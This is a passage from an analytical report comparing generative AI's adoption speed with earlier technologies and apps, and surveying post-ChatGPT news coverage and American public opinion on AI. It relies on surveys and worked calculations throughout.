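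None of these international surveys covers India, China or Nigeria, so they miss many of the places where OpenAI reports the fastest relative growth. The surveys of workers and firms also leave out students, retired people and anyone else without a job. Company data can fill some of the gap, but it often uses a different denominator, such as internet users instead of the whole population. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's estimate that 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. Nearly everyone in those countries is online, so the share of the whole population is not much lower. In a country where half the population is offline, 30% of internet users would be 15% of the population.

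## Whether ChatGPT spread faster than earlier technologies

Generative AI reached a larger share of American adults in its first years than the personal computer (PC) or the internet did, and this holds for any reasonable choice of starting dates. ChatGPT also reached a billion users sooner than TikTok, Instagram or Facebook, although far more people were online when it launched than when they did. It is much less clear that generative AI's share of working time has grown faster than the PC's did. That last comparison depends on the starting dates, which people are included and what counts as use.

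### The PC and the internet

To compare generative AI with the PC and the internet, Bick and colleagues count years from each technology's first mass-market product, and they chose the starting dates partly by asking ChatGPT. For the PC, they use August 1981, when IBM released the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet, they use April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its network, NSFNET, and the internet opened to commercial traffic. For generative AI, they use the release of ChatGPT.

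| | Generative AI | PC | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | November 2022 | August 1981 | April 1995 |
| Share of people who use it | 39.6% after 2 years | 20% after 3 years | 20% after 2 years |
| Share of workers who use it for work | 27% after 2 years | 25% after 3 years | – |
| Share of people who use it outside work | 34% after 2 years | 5% after 3 years | – |
| Time to reach about 40% of people | 2 years | 12 years | 5 years |

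The PC's starting date is disputable, because three popular home computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, came out in 1977. Counting from then instead, the PC took seven years to reach a quarter of workers and about 16 years to reach 40% of people, which makes the PC look slower and generative AI's lead larger.

Generative AI's spread looks slower if it is dated from OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, which adds about two years. Generative AI would then have reached about 40% of people after four years, still sooner than the internet did. At work, it would have reached 27% after four years, compared with 25% after three for the PC, so the PC might have been slightly ahead. The 2020 date is a strict test, though, because few people outside software companies had a practical way to use GPT-3.

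In a February 2025 working paper, Bick and colleagues concluded that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. In the published version, they found that it had spread faster. Their conclusion probably changed because they corrected for respondents who had said they did not know what generative AI was. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming put use at work at 33.3% in August 2024 and 31.0% that November, well above the original estimate of 27%.

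The newer data also allow a comparison with computers at the same age. The government asked about computer use in October 1984, 38 months after the IBM PC came out. ChatGPT reached that age at the end of January 2026, just before the survey's February round. In that round, 43% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used computers for theirs in 1984. Among all working-age adults, 58% used generative AI for any purpose, compared with 20% for computers.

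Differences in the age groups covered have little effect on the comparison. The PC and generative AI figures both cover Americans aged 18 to 64. The early internet figures, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, cover all ages, which could make internet adoption look slower. However, a government survey of 18- to 64-year-olds gives similar rates for the years that both cover.

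The definitions of use differ more. In 1984, the government asked workers whether they used "a computer", so a clerk at a mainframe terminal could say yes without using a PC. The 25% figure for PCs is therefore too high. The question about private computer use covered only computers at home, while the one about generative AI covers use anywhere outside work, including on a phone. This difference somewhat inflates the gap between 5% and 34% but cannot explain most of it.

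### Why uptake was so fast

Early uptake of the PC and generative AI was similar at work but very different at home, which suggests that price was a main cause of the difference. Neither cost the user anything at work, where employers paid for the PCs in 1984. At home, a PC was expensive and generative AI was not. Home computers also had fewer uses in 1984, so price may not explain the whole gap.

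Going online in the 1990s required a computer, a modem and a contract with an internet provider. Someone who already had a phone or laptop with internet access needed no new equipment or contract to use ChatGPT. It required no installation, so a person who heard about it at lunch could try it before going back to work.

The early users also differed. In 1984, women were more likely than men to use a computer at work (30% to 22%), because employers had given computers to secretaries, most of whom were women. In 2024, men were more likely than women to use generative AI (29% to 24%), perhaps partly because many workers chose it for themselves. In a 2025 Epoch AI poll of American adults, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot.

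Use is also weaker evidence of value when a technology costs little. A household that bought a computer in 1984 must have expected a lot from it, while someone who asks a free chatbot one question may expect very little. Bick and colleagues similarly note that equal adoption rates at work do not mean that workers benefit equally from the two technologies.

### The race to a billion users

ChatGPT took about 44 months from its launch to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data, compared with 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. Two assistants built into existing products, Meta AI and Gemini, reached a billion sooner by their owners' counts. For about two and a half years, TikTok had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age, but it had absorbed the users of another app, Musical.ly, in its first year.

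Counting from launch favors ChatGPT, which was open to the public in many countries from its first day. Facebook began at a single university and opened to everyone only in September 2006, and Instagram had no Android version until 18 months after launch. Even counting from those later dates, Facebook took 72 months and Instagram 74, both longer than ChatGPT.

The definition of use works against ChatGPT, because its billion are weekly users and the others' are monthly users. The date of its first billion monthly users has to be estimated. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026. OpenAI's weekly count would have been about 950 million then if it grew steadily between February and July. The ratio is

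monthly users / weekly users = 1,100 / 950 ≈ 1.15

If the ratio of 1.15 monthly users to each weekly user also held earlier, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users when it had about 870 million weekly users. It had 800 million weekly users in early October 2025 and then added about 20 million a month, so it reached 870 million in late January 2026, 38 months after launch. This estimate combines two sources that have disagreed before. Sensor Tower's figures alone show only that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, its 42nd month, but either date increases its lead over TikTok.

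The number of people online changes the picture more. Roughly 0.9 billion people used the internet when Facebook launched in 2004, 2 billion when Instagram launched in 2010, 3.6 billion when TikTok launched internationally in 2017, and 5.3 billion when ChatGPT launched. A service's growth relative to its potential audience is

monthly growth rate = 1 billion / (months to a billion × people online)

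For ChatGPT, this is 1,000 million / (44 × 5,300 million), or 0.43% of people online per month.

Using the number of people online at launch overstates Facebook's uptake, because it compares a billion users with only 0.9 billion people online. Most of Facebook's potential audience came online later. The last column of the table therefore uses the number online when each service reached a billion users: about 2.4 billion people for Facebook, 3.9 billion for Instagram, 4.9 billion for TikTok and 6 billion for ChatGPT.

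| Service | Months to a billion | Users gained per month | Rate, people online at launch | Rate, people online at a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 44 | 23 million | 0.43% | 0.38% |
| ChatGPT, monthly users (estimate) | 38 | 26 million | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| TikTok | 49 | 20 million | 0.57% | 0.42% |
| Instagram | 92 | 11 million | 0.54% | 0.28% |
| Facebook | 103 | 10 million | 1.08% | 0.40% |

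Relative to the number of people it could reach, ChatGPT grew about as fast as TikTok. It comes last by one version of the calculation and first, by a very small margin, by the other, but the figures for people online are rounded, so small differences mean little. Its record in months is due in large part to the billions of people who had come online before 2022.

Social networks are also of little use until a person's friends have joined, whereas a chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people use it. Growing at a similar rate is therefore arguably the greater achievement for TikTok or Facebook.

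### A century of household technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) argues that AI has spread unusually fast, even compared with a long trend towards faster adoption. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI's fitted trend puts the time to reach 70% at around 40 years for technologies introduced in 1900 and around 17 years for those introduced in 2000.

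If the trend continued to 2022, a typical new household technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 12 years to reach 50%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later. Use of generative AI as a whole passed 50% of working-age adults in the spring of 2025, after about two and a half years, according to the revised survey series.

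The trend rests on a few technologies that did eventually reach 70%, but even large errors in it would not close a gap of this size. Another weakness in the comparison is that most of the older technologies, such as the telephone, had to be bought, and several needed wires to every house, while ChatGPT reached people through phones, computers and networks that had taken decades to spread. Epoch AI suggests that better infrastructure explains part of the long-run trend. Its comparison also mixes household ownership with individual use.

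Epoch AI considers the objection that the history of AI should start earlier. It accepts GPT-3 as a possible starting point but finds that AI spread faster than the trend even with two years added. It rejects language models from before 2020 as a starting point because they were much less useful. It is less sure about the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. Google Search may have used transformers to serve billions of people before ChatGPT existed, but nobody calls them early adopters of generative AI.

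### Whether trying a free tool is diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the claim of unusually fast adoption. In an essay of April 2025, and in a later guide to it in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They write in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new tool to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but how far the tool has spread depends on whether people use it, for how long and for what.

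In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay, Narayanan divides the development and spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, had to reorganize production before they gained much from electric power. ChatGPT's user count measures only the third stage.

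Narayanan and Kapoor say that charts like the one of ChatGPT's first 100 million users capture curious people who will try anything with enough publicity, and that growth slowed sharply afterwards. A slowdown fits the United States fairly well, since about 45% of working-age adults took up generative AI in the 21 months to August 2024 and another 17% did so in the next 21 months. But ChatGPT's worldwide growth sped up between November 2023 and early 2025.

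Their other evidence concerns how people use AI. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. But according to the guide, use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. So part of the delay came from a menu that few people opened, an obstacle OpenAI removed with one product update. Medicine is a better example of slow uptake. Most American doctors said they used AI in 2024, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

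Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why adoption feels faster than it is. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home. Today a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it, even if most decide not to.

### How much working time involves AI

*AI as Normal Technology* reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC, after accounting for hours of use and the PC's high price. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that the argument depends on "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure".

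The figure of 0.5% to 3.5% came from the first report by Bick and colleagues. They have since raised it to 1% to 5% for late 2024 in the working paper, and to 1% to 7% in the published version. The ranges are wide because respondents choose from broad categories. According to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, workers report whether they used AI on one workday, more than one, or every workday, and whether they used it for less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours each day.

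Suppose someone works 40 hours over five days and uses AI on more than one day but not every day, for 15 minutes to an hour on each of those days. Their weekly use could be anywhere from half an hour (two days of 15 minutes) to four hours (four days of an hour). The researchers take the midpoint, 2.25 hours, which is 5.6% of that person's working week, but the true share could be as low as 1.25% or as high as 10%.

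By this measure, the share of work hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the hours by the users separates breadth from intensity:

late 2024: 4.1 / 28.2 ≈ 14.5% of a weekly user's hours

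mid-2026: 6.3 / 39.2 ≈ 16.1% of a weekly user's hours

The number of weekly users grew by 39%, while the average time each user spent with AI grew by about 11%. About three-quarters of the growth in hours therefore came from new users. Existing users may have increased their use by more than 11% if new users spent less time with AI and lowered the average.

Nobody measured hours of computer use in 1984 in the same way, so the claim about the PC can only be tested roughly. If 25% of workers used a computer, they would have needed to spend a quarter of their working time on it, or about ten hours a week, to match generative AI's 6.3% of all hours. Many secretaries and programmers probably did, but managers who only looked at an occasional report did not. The PC could well have taken up more working time than generative AI at the same age, so Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about work. The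 claim is hard to defend outside work, because only 5% of people used a computer at home.

Other data also suggest that AI use at work is widespread but still fairly limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of US Census Bureau data, finds that 57% of the firms that used AI in late 2025 and early 2026 used it in three or fewer business functions. Bick and colleagues find that fewer than 3% of work tasks have an adoption rate above 50%. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common method based on their tasks predicts 61%. The researchers link such gaps to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, the kinds of obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

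However, the same study finds that workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. If learning causes this, use will grow as people gain experience, even if no one new adopts AI. Another possible explanation is that the most enthusiastic workers started first.

Evidence on private use is less consistent. Epoch AI cites a statement by Altman that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed rose 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. ChatGPT's users increased about threefold in that time, so the text per user may have grown up to 20-fold. But that total includes other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, and longer replies would raise it even if people's habits stayed the same. Time spent in the app is less affected by these factors. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in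 November 2025, only 6% more than in March. Gemini users spent 11 minutes, more than twice as long as in March. In three rounds of an American poll between June and November 2025, the share of people who used AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% to 38.9%.

### What the curve says about the ceiling

The revised American series from Bick and colleagues has eight quarterly points, from August 2024 to May 2026. These are enough to fit a logistic curve but too few to determine its ceiling, so the table shows the best-fitting curve for each of three assumed ceilings. The "typical miss" is the root-mean-square distance between the curve and the eight points.

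| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate per year | Typical miss | Forecast for May 2028 | Forecast for May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.8 points | 70% | 74% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 0.7 points | 74% | 80% |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.6 points | 78% | 88% |

Each round of the survey has about 5,000 respondents, so chance would typically move a result by about 0.7 percentage points, and by somewhat more after weighting. The three curves fit almost equally well, but their projections for 2030 differ by 14 percentage points, or nearly 30 million working-age Americans. A straight line that rises by 9.7 points a year fits as well as any of them, although it would pass 100% in 2030. Growth in the survey results has not yet slowed in a way that would show where use will level off.

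All three curves also fail when extended backwards. They imply that about a quarter of working-age Americans already used generative AI on the day ChatGPT launched, which is impossible. Growth must have been much steeper in the first 21 months than since, so a single logistic curve cannot describe the whole period.

The recent pace of adoption is close to the internet's. Internet use in the United States rose from 20% to 60% between its second and seventh years, about eight points a year. It then took another two decades to reach 90%, although at the earlier rate everyone would have been online by year 12.

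## How news and social media covered AI after the launch

Popular news sites published about six times as many articles on AI in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. More of the coverage was about danger, although much of it stayed neutral or positive. Other AI products and public warnings soon added to the coverage, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the number of people using ChatGPT.

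### The amount of coverage

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with the launch in the middle. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a 6.4-fold increase. The tenfold increase reported in the study's abstract does not match these figures.

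At most of the sites, 50% to 75% of the AI articles published after the launch mentioned ChatGPT. If that range holds for the whole sample, 210 to 420 AI articles a month did not mention it, compared with 132 AI articles a month before the launch. So interest in AI in general grew too. It was already high, as coverage had been growing since the mid-2010s.

Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favor recent pages and so exaggerate the increase. However, *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) found nearly the same growth using a different source, the media database Muck Rack. Over the same twelve months, the number of headlines about AI in ten newspapers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany rose 5.2-fold, from 273 to 1,409.

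In the United Kingdom, most of the increase in AI headlines came some time after the launch. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 headlines from January to May 2023: 38 in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. That is a fivefold increase, although Roe and Perkins call it threefold in their conclusion. The largest monthly rise came in February, more than two months after ChatGPT opened to the public.

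### Danger and tone

Ryazanov and colleagues analyzed the articles with software that labels the situation a sentence describes, such as someone giving a warning. Situations involving danger appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. Two of the researchers then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped against some other danger.

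For a general reader, the growth in the number of articles mattered more than the change in their content. Based on the percentages, about 50 articles a month mentioned danger before the launch and 377 did after it. If the share mentioning danger had stayed at 37.7%, the monthly count would still have risen to 317. The larger number of articles therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the increase.

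Studies of the tone of AI coverage seem to contradict each other. Roe and Perkins classed 37% of British headlines as "impending danger" and only 13% as being about AI's benefits. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, used a language model to rate 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. It rated 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative.

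Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. One of the British headlines reported that OpenAI's chief had urged American senators to regulate AI "amid risk of catastrophe". Roe and Perkins counted it as impending danger, but a calm article about the same hearing could be rated neutral in tone. Headlines also have to attract readers, so they may be more alarming than their articles. About 12% of the articles in Xian and colleagues' sample also came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases.

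Comparing the same newspapers before and after the launch gives better evidence of a change in tone. *An Alien in the Newsroom* found that positive sentiment in headlines fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%. Its index of "AI anxiety", which combines nine features of the headlines, rose by 61% in regional newspapers but fell by 7% in national ones. The nine features did not vary together very consistently, so the index is weaker evidence than the counts of positive and negative headlines.

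Later studies suggest that tone depends heavily on who is speaking. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three American daily newspapers, found mostly cautious coverage, but the tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma, a media analysis company, studied 12,000 articles from 2025 and rated 57% of the coverage as positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma's findings do not show that coverage became more positive after 2023, because Carma studied different outlets and used its own ratings.

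### Which social questions rose, and when

People on Twitter were discussing cheating, jobs and false information within a week of the launch. For *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected 10,732 English tweets about ChatGPT from 5 to 7 December 2022. They used software to sort the tweets into nine topics and read 100 from each. The largest topic was future careers, where 75% of the tweets they read were positive and 16% negative. Some programmers expected to lose their jobs, while others expected small teams to build valuable companies.

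Education had the highest share of negative tweets of any topic, at 32%, although 52% of the tweets about it were positive. Critics expected students to hand in essays that plagiarism software could not detect. Other users complained that ChatGPT gave wrong answers in a confident tone, and some cited a temporary ban on its answers at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. These were the views of early users who chose to tweet about ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what the wider public thought.

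Leiter and colleagues studied 300,000 tweets and found that sentiment was positive in English but more negative in other languages, according to *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023).

The dispute over copyright started with image generators, some of which came out months before ChatGPT. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, analyzed about three million tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 that named a generative AI tool. People in most occupations were more positive about these tools than in their usual tweets. Illustrators were by far the most negative, mainly because companies had trained the tools on artists' work without consent. The subject later also reached the news through the strike by Hollywood writers and actors. Xian and colleagues found a distinct group of articles about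 the strike, as did Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) in *Method, Mind, and Morality*.

Fear that AI could destroy humanity was prominent in the news by the end of February 2023. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023), published on 1 March, criticized a *TIME* cover story arguing that self-improving AI could "potentially wipe out humanity". Three weeks later, an open letter called for a pause in AI development. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) links the letter and other news events at the time to increasingly fearful language, including historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI tools "threaten the survival of human civilisation".

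The data from Ryazanov and colleagues fit this account only partly. The share of sentences about danger that described broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can do most things humans can, made up about 1.9% of coverage in both periods. Their number rose from 15 to 100 because total coverage grew. The researchers attribute much of the shift towards danger to specific problems such as fraud and abuse.

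Within three months of the launch, journalists were also writing about their own emotional encounters with chatbots. Techdirt mocked articles describing how "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, had tried to break up a marriage or amazed the writer with its personality. Tweets about AI and companionship tended to concern older people instead. In the 1.39 million tweets that Anthis and colleagues collected from verified accounts between January 2018 and April 2023, the words most closely tied to the topic were "elderly", "older people" and "ElliQ", a companion robot for older people.

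Ryazanov and colleagues found reports of chatbots harming users' mental health in the first six months after the launch, but this was still a minor subject a year and a half later. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include job losses, received the most attention, while risks from human-computer interaction, which include unhealthy reliance on a chatbot, received less. If companionship and mental health became major subjects in the news, they probably did so after October 2024.

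The same study found that right-leaning outlets in the United States wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Roe and Perkins had found little difference between left- and right-leaning British newspapers in early 2023. AI may have become more political since then, or the two countries may differ.

Coverage also differed by country in the articles that Xian and colleagues studied. Regulation and security was the most common subject in Canada (35%) and the United Kingdom (31%). In India, 38% of articles were about the products and technology of AI companies.

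### How the 100 million figure travelled

UBS estimated from website traffic that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and many readers learned of this through a single Reuters story. The wording of the estimate changed as others repeated it.

| Text | 100 million users | Speed record |
|---|---|---|
| UBS analysts, as quoted by Reuters | an estimate from Similarweb data | "we cannot recall a faster ramp" |
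| Reuters, February 2023 | "is estimated to have reached" | the fastest in history, according to UBS |
| ZDNET, February 2023 | "estimates", but without "monthly" | a fact in the headline, an opinion of UBS in the text |
| *An Alien in the Newsroom*, 2024 | a fact | a fact |
| Fortune, 2025 | a fact | a fact |

Hu first turned the analysts' cautious remark into an outright claim that ChatGPT had set a record. ZDNET then put the claim in a headline, *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time*, so people who read only the headline would take it as established.

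Retellings of the user figure kept the word "estimated" for longer. *An Alien in the Newsroom*, a study of how headlines distort AI, omits the word and cites Reuters, so readers must check the citation to learn that the number was an estimate. Two of the four retellings in the table drop the word, but four texts are too few to show how often this happened across the press.

The earlier figure, a million users in five days, had spread in a similar way. Within weeks of the launch, Haque and colleagues compared it with the time other services took to reach a million, which was about 75 days for Instagram, 300 for Facebook and 1,200 for Netflix. ChatGPT's users had signed up to a free website, while Netflix's customers paid for a subscription.

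### The loop between attention and uptake

A large user count makes news, and news can bring more users. An invented example shows how strong this loop would need to be to matter. Suppose every 1,000 new users lead to one extra article, and each article brings 400 new users. An initial 1,000 users then bring 400 more, who bring 160 more, and so on:

total new users = 1,000 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1,667

The loop adds two-thirds to the original number and then fades. If each article brought more than 1,000 users, every round would be larger than the last until few people were left to join. Nobody knows the actual numbers for ChatGPT.

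User numbers made news themselves, as when Reuters built its headline and opening around UBS's estimate. But the volume of coverage did not closely follow the number of users. Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website rose by 62.5% between January and February 2023, while the number of British headlines rose by 250%. Either the extra headlines had other causes as well, or editors were slow to notice how many people were already using ChatGPT.

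Evidence that news brings users is weaker. Visits more than doubled between December and January, before the jump in British headlines. ChatGPT also gained its first million sign-ups in five days, with no press coverage before the launch. Much of its early growth probably came from people who saw what others had done with it. Haque and colleagues noticed that tweets with screenshots of ChatGPT's jokes and stories got a lot of engagement, and suggest that this may have helped it to spread. Miyazaki and colleagues extracted 93,623 prompts from such screenshots, including many requests for raps and poems. Screenshots can both advertise ChatGPT and teach people how to use it, because they show the prompt and the reply. However, neither study links the tweets to sign-ups.

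Heavy coverage also did not guarantee growth. British headline coverage peaked in May 2023, but visits to ChatGPT's website fell by almost 10% in June.

### Why before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate uptake

There was much other AI news in the six months after the launch. Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. Google introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft presented the new Bing a day later. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the open letter appeared on 22 March. The White House met the heads of large technology companies on 4 May. Xian and colleagues found that articles about companies' AI technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February, and articles about regulation and security in the week of 7 May. Comparing the periods before and after 30 November 2022 counts all of this coverage as an effect of the launch.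 Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes.

Removing articles about these events would not solve the problem, because ChatGPT's popularity caused some of the events. One article in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample mentions that Google's chief executive had issued a "code red" over the threat from ChatGPT. If Google hurried to release Bard because so many people were using ChatGPT, coverage of Bard is partly a result of that use. GPT-4 is different, since OpenAI would presumably have released a better model anyway.

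Miyazaki and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing each Twitter user's tweets about AI in the 60 days before and after that user first mentioned a generative AI tool. These first mentions fell on different dates, so an event such as the launch of Bing did not affect everyone at the same point in the comparison. People tweeted about AI more often after their first mention, but overall their tweets did not become more positive or negative. A person may mention ChatGPT for the first time because they have just become interested in AI, so this design does not prove that using the tool caused the additional tweets.

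A stronger design would compare local newspapers in places where ChatGPT spread at different speeds. Bing and GPT-4 were news everywhere, so their effect should largely cancel out:

effect of faster uptake = change where uptake was fast − change where uptake was slow

Suppose newspapers in both groups published two articles a month about AI before the launch. Six months later, they publish 14 a month where uptake was fast and 10 where it was slow. The difference of four is an estimate of how many articles faster uptake added. It leaves out the effect of ChatGPT's worldwide popularity on every newspaper, which is part of the increase of eight articles a month that both groups share.

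The comparison would mislead if uptake was fastest in places such as university towns, where newspapers respond more strongly to any news about AI. Researchers could check this by comparing how newspapers covered the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If newspapers in the places with the fastest uptake already reacted more strongly to that release, uptake of ChatGPT cannot fully explain the difference in coverage.

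Testing whether news coverage increased sign-ups requires changes in coverage that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. For example, an election or an earthquake can push AI out of the news for several days. If sign-ups then fall more than use of other websites does, coverage was probably bringing in some of the new users. For either test, OpenAI would need to publish or share the number of new users by place and day.

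## How public opinion moved as use spread

Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came before most of the growth in ChatGPT use. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It has stayed close to that level since, while the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled.

### Concern beside use

The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The answers in the table come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the figures on ChatGPT use come from Gottfried and colleagues.

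| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Pew conducted its 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the results are close to a baseline. The figures on use come from separate surveys, conducted weeks or months before the ones on concern. Until 2025, Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use it, which is a narrower question, so use may have grown slightly more than the table suggests.

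People's own use of ChatGPT cannot explain all of the 14-point rise in concern in 2023. In the previous December, 38% of people were more concerned than excited. If the 18% who had used ChatGPT by July started out as concerned as everyone else, and all of them became more concerned than excited, total concern would have risen by only 0.18 × (100 − 38), or 11 points. Many users liked ChatGPT, so a large part of the rise must have happened among people who had never used it.

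The share of people who noticed AI in their daily lives didn't grow either. In December 2022, 28% told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 22% in February 2024. But the share who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% to 33% by August 2023.

News coverage grew and dealt more often with danger in those months, but it did not appear to shift opinion in the Netherlands. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combined repeated surveys of a Dutch sample with a computer analysis of the news. The public quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but exposure to news about it did not change people's views of its effect on society. The study also found no clear sign of a moral panic in Dutch news, so the result may not apply to countries with more alarming coverage.

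The meaning of "AI" may also have changed. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) points out that Pew introduced its 2021 question by describing programs that learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". When Pew asked in 2026 what kind of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots, by far the most common answer. Some people who were relaxed about software that sorts photographs may worry more about software that writes essays. Pew had not asked what comes to mind before, so nobody can say how much of the trend this change in meaning explains.

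Since 2023, the total has been stable, but concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Changes in use do not neatly explain the changes in concern. Over the past year, ChatGPT use grew in every age group except under-30s, whose concern rose most, by eight points. Concern fell by five points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by three points in both the 30-to-49 and 65-and-over groups, though a three-point change in a single age group could easily be chance. Expectations about jobs may better explain the rise among under-30s. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 64% to 71%.

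By contrast, Gallup's long-running survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Nearly four in ten adults now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew's measure of concern rose by only two points in that year. But Pew asks how people feel about AI rather than how they judge its effects, and someone can be nervous about AI for years before concluding that it does more harm than good.

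### What the polls of 2026 asked

More Americans are negative than positive about AI in all five surveys that Roser compared. He used only surveys that recruit people at random. The size of the gap depends heavily on the answer options.

| Poll, 2026 | Subject of the question | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
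| Pew, February | effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Pew, February | effect on you personally over 20 years | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September | more good or more harm in your daily life | 34% | not offered | 53% |

The negative share is almost the same in Pew's June survey and the Quinnipiac poll, but the positive share is nearly four times as high in the Quinnipiac poll, which offered no middle answer. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who feel "equally concerned and excited" would choose the positive answer if they had to pick a side. The finding that about half of Americans are negative is therefore more reliable than the finding that only one in eleven is positive.

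People are also less gloomy about their own prospects than about society's, perhaps because they judge their own partly from experience and society's from what they read. Pew's figures cannot show whether this is the reason.

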